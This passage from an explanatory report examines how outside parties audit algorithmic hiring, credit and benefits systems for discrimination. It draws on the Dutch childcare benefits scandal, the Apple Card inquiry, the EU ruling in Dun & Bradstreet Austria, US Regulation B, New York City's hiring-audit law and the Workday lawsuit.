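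Individual records allow such comparisons, but the records need to be numerous and complete. When the true gap between Black and white people was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records showed a gap in the opposite direction, as did 25% of samples of 500. If an auditor reran the model on records that lacked an important input, a large disparity could appear much smaller.

Organisations sometimes offer auditors *synthetic data*, artificial records designed to resemble the real ones without exposing anyone's details. In the simulations, synthetic data consistently made real disparities look smaller. One generator, PrivBayes, produced data in which groups appeared to be treated equally whether the true disparity was large or small. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that synthetic data should not replace real data in fairness audits.

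An auditor who has records but can't run the model can try to train a copy. Auditing with the copy was about as reliable as auditing with the real model's predictions, but for the reoffending data it required a sample about 160% larger. The auditor also had to know the type of model and its settings, which a vendor may not disclose.

| Access | What auditors can learn | What remains unknown | Example |
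|---|---|---|---|
| Totals for each group | Overall selection rates, and error rates if the totals include outcomes | Gaps within particular jobs, stages or years | The pooled pymetrics figures |
| Individual decision records | Where gaps occur, how they change and whether scores match later outcomes | Why the model gave a particular score | COMPAS and Barcelona Activa |
| Ability to run the model | The effect of changing an input, and results for jobs a person never applied for | Why the developers built it that way | The test of 939 pymetrics applicants |
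| The model and its development records | How it combines inputs, and how the developers chose the target and training data | How it affects groups in practice, unless decision records are also available | The child-welfare system |

ProPublica could measure the difference in COMPAS error rates but could not trace it to particular inputs, because Northpointe kept the specific calculations secret. The company told ProPublica only the basics of the formula, which derives scores from 137 questions. Even full access to a model is not enough. DUO's scoring rules fit into a few short tables, but auditors needed national statistics to find out how the rules affected students of different origins.

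Access also usually depends on the organisation under audit. pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing theirs. They recommend that legislators consider requiring hiring vendors to give independent researchers access, as EU law already does for very large online platforms.

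## What failures, court cases and compliance checks reveal

Parliaments, regulators and courts can demand documents and question officials, whereas outside researchers could not have forced pymetrics to share its hiring records. Official files can show why an organisation built a system as it did and how its staff responded to complaints. They do not reliably show how often such systems fail, because most investigations start with a complaint that attracted unusual attention.

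### Nationality in Dutch fraud checks

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013, its benefits office used a risk model to choose which applications staff should check by hand. The model learned from earlier applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality had some connection with the rules, since foreign applicants had to be living in the country lawfully to qualify, but nationality alone could not show which foreign parents were entitled to the allowance. The office could have checked residence status directly. The authority also found that the office had used nationality in searches for organised fraud.

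Staff reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores. According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), staff received no information about why the model had scored an application so high. Without that information, a reviewer can look for errors in the application but can't judge whether the suspicion was reasonable.

Parents knew even less, because the office stopped payments or demanded money back without properly explaining what was wrong. When parents obtained their files in 2019, officials had blacked out many of the pages. The office also reclaimed whole allowances over small errors. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share could owe the full €10,000.

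The Dutch childcare benefits scandal took years to emerge. In 2014, the tax authority's benefits office stopped the allowances of several hundred families who used the same childminding agency. The National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of 232 of them in 2017, and the parents' lawyer, members of parliament and journalists then pressed for documents. A parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers under oath in 2020. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021.

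These investigations explain how the failure happened, but not how much nationality raised a typical risk score or how many families were checked because of it. Human fraud investigators, not the model, singled out many of the worst-affected families. The harsh recovery rules then left families who failed a check with ruinous debts, and a faithful explanation of the risk score would not have changed those rules.

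### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks in the state, opened an investigation into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

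The regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share their money can still have different credit records, for example when one holds the family's credit cards and the other is only an authorised user. The regulator did find poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which had left customers without adequate reasons for their credit limits.

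Neither the Dutch parents nor the Apple Card customers got proper reasons for the decisions about them, but only the Dutch investigation found discrimination. A missing explanation is therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment, as is a striking difference between two customers. The regulator's finding on Apple Card covers only one lender in one state, so it does not show that credit scoring in general is free of discrimination.

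### What European law requires of an explanation

The leading European ruling on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy.

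The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given some socio-demographic data equal weight, and supplied a score that suggested very good credit. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong, since the company's assessment had led to a refusal. If so, the explanation was clearly unfaithful, because it pointed to the opposite decision.

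An Austrian court had already ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. But the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing more. CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to list what she would need:

- the personal data that the agency had used
- the formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had given her for each factor
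- the intervals within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation

The Court of Justice, however, held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement. The complexity of a system does not excuse its operator from explaining it. The agency also had to explain any difference between the favourable result it had given CK and the result of the actual assessment.

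In this report's terms, an explanation must be both faithful and usable. It must describe the calculation "actually applied", not a plausible substitute, and the recipient must be able to follow it. An accurate but unintelligible formula is therefore not enough. The explanation must also help people contest the decision, not just accept it, because that is the purpose of the right.

The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell CK to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. Because many such explanations are available, a national court that accepts one would still need to ask how the lender chose it.

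The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets to withhold information. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that a country can't decide in advance that access must be refused in every such case. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much to disclose. The same procedure applies when an explanation contains other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might.

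This gives the information to someone who can compare the explanation with the model, which an applicant usually can't do. It works only if the authority has the expertise, and it can be slow. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour.

The GDPR right at issue applies to decisions made solely by automated means. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person makes the final decision. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer reviews a model's score, the lender would have to explain the officer's decision as well as the score.

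The Act also addresses the problem faced by the auditors of the Dutch student grant system, who had no ethnicity data on individual students. It originally let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A 2026 amendment widened this legal basis. It also postponed most duties on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, so evidence of how well those duties work will take time to appear.

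### Reasons for credit denial in the United States

US lenders have a more specific duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender that refuses an applicant must state its specific, principal reasons, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023). This duty also requires explanations to be faithful, but it doesn't require the lender to say what change would have led to approval.

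Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for denying credit. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, said that lenders using complex models often cannot just tick the closest reason on the list. For example, if a model rejects an applicant because of where they shop, ticking "insufficient income" would give the applicant a false reason, even if it is the closest one on the form.

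The CFPB has since withdrawn this guidance, which is now on the agency's *Withdrawn Guidance* list. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that the agency withdrew several items on credit denials by AI or complex models at the same time. Withdrawing guidance does not repeal the regulation it interpreted. The CFPB amended Regulation B itself in April 2026, but none of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the duty to give reasons. Lenders therefore still have to give accurate reasons, but they have less official advice on how to do so when a model is complex.

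The larger change took effect on 21 July 2026, when Regulation B began stating that the Act does not cover *disparate impact*, where a rule looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the Act.

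The effect is clearest for the lender that approves everyone from one postcode and nobody else. It would have to tell refused applicants that their address was the reason, which would be accurate but would not reveal that it approves group B at half the rate of group A. The CFPB, the federal agency best placed to find that gap, has stopped looking for gaps of this kind and would no longer pursue the lender over it unless the lender had chosen the postcode in order to exclude group B.

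### What New York City's hiring audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. It does not require them to explain individual rejections.

The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. It does not have to cover age or disability. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor compares selection rates. If it only scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

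The median can be a poor substitute for an employer's real threshold. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92, the only figure the audit would report. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 published reports. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had posted one. Some of the audits contained almost no evidence about real hiring. Auditors may use artificial "test data" when there are too few real records, and in one case they generated applicants' scores with a random number function. An audit of random scores would tend to find equal treatment whatever the tool did.

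An employer may also rely on records pooled from other employers that use the same tool, even if few or none of the records are its own. Pooling can hide large gaps in particular jobs, as the pymetrics data showed. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer itself, and 62% of the audits did not identify the job.

The choice of comparison group also affected results. Under the law, auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. If a tool selects 60% of one group, 50% of a second and 42% of a third, the third group's ratio should be 0.70, but comparing it with the second group gives 0.84.

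In 83% of the audits, demographic data were missing for some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that each group could have had. If a tool selected $s$ of the $n$ applicants known to belong to a group, and $x$ applicants did not state their group, then

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

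For example, suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the most selected group had a selection rate of 45%. The reported impact ratio would be 0.89. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, the true rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, and the impact ratio from 0.59 to 1.33.

Under the extreme assumption that all applicants with missing data could belong to the same group, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that these applicants were distributed across groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. That is still too high for a reader to treat a published ratio of 0.85 as a pass.

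### Why a missing audit proves so little

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the results and contacting the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

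The study can't establish that the 95% broke the law. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same tool and only one of them need an audit, and a job seeker would have no way to tell which. For example, an employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and gives interviews and references 30% each needs an audit. An employer that gives interviews 40% and the score 30% doesn't, provided the score never overrules the other factors.

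The researchers call this situation *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, may have decided its tool is exempt, or may have an audit that it keeps private. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

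The published audits also looked unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors said in a related set of interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues explain that an employer might do this because a low published ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs more than the fine. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuous violation. The interviews make selective publication likely, though they can't show how common it is.

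Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. This seems to contradict the favourable picture, but much of the difference arises because they counted audits, whereas the earlier figures counted ratios. Two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and their 14 combinations give up to 23 ratios per audit. If each ratio had the 2.3% chance of being low that the earlier figures imply, independently of the others, roughly 40% of audits with all 23 ratios would still contain at least one low ratio. The two sets of figures can therefore describe similar data.

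### How the city enforced its own law

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called the enforcement system ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

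The city reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The city had rarely used its own procedures for investigating violations or sought help from its technology office.

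The difference between 1 and 17 is strong evidence that the city's checks were weak, because both teams examined the same companies. The 17 were potential violations, and one company could account for several, so the count does not show that 17 companies broke the law. Both reviews covered only companies that had published an audit and provide no evidence about the much larger number that had not.

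The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it would have had little evidence even if non-compliance were common, because complaints were being misdirected and it made few proactive checks. The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which does audits under the law and would gain business from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

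*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect or using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. The law also requires employers to tell employees about their use of AI, but the state has postponed the detailed rules. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires notices instead of audits. An earlier version would have required employers to give rejected candidates the core reasons for the decision, but legislators removed that provision.

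### What the Workday lawsuit can bring into the open

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools had discriminated against him and other applicants to many employers. Workday denies this, saying in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its technology looks only at qualifications, "not protected traits", and that it does not make hiring decisions. Even if the tools look only at qualifications, they could still discriminate through proxies for those traits, which is part of what the plaintiffs allege.

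The court has so far ruled mainly on which claims may go ahead. At this stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim.

| Issue | What the plaintiffs allege | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The tools disadvantage Black, female, disabled and over-40 applicants | Nothing yet on whether this is true |
| Responsibility of a vendor | Workday screens applicants on behalf of employers | Workday can plausibly count as the employers' agent, but not as an employment agency |
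| Older applicants | The tools have a disparate impact on people over 40 | They may join a collective claim for now, and Workday may challenge the grouping later |
| Proxies for disability | The tools can use signs of illness, such as medical leave | The claim may proceed |
| California law | Workday runs the screening from its California headquarters | The claims may proceed, even for applicants and jobs elsewhere |
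| Asian American applicants | The tools discriminate against them | Dismissed because the plaintiffs had no permission to add the claim |

*Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (Akin Gump, 2026) reports the decision about agents, and *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government) reports the one about older applicants. The last three rows come from an order of 22 June 2026, which *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes in detail. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported the most recent ruling on 6 July. The judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a decision that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

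The decision about agents could matter well beyond this case. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, although the vendor usually builds the model and controls the information needed to test it. If a vendor can be liable as an agent, applicants can sue the company that knows how the tool works and demand its documents through *discovery*, in which each side must disclose relevant evidence.

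Discovery has limits, however. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports an order of 29 May 2026 on three kinds of evidence, one of which was the results of Workday's own bias tests. The court refused the plaintiffs' request for these results. It held that they were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice. It also held that Workday did not have to reveal the results just because it had publicly mentioned testing for bias. A company that organises its tests in this way can therefore advertise them and keep the findings secret.

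The plaintiffs also asked for records of the people who had applied to Workday's customers, which would allow the most direct test, comparing how the tools treated different groups. The court found that Workday had no legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand, so it could not be made to produce the records. When the plaintiffs asked the customers instead, some told them to ask Workday. The court encouraged the parties to work together on the problem.

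The plaintiffs obtained an order for documents on Workday's own workforce and its compliance as a federal contractor. Workday uses the same tools for its hiring, so these documents may show whether it knew of possible disparities. But they cover only one employer, and a gap in its workforce could have causes other than the software. The plaintiffs still need applicant records from Workday's customers to measure what the tools did across many employers.
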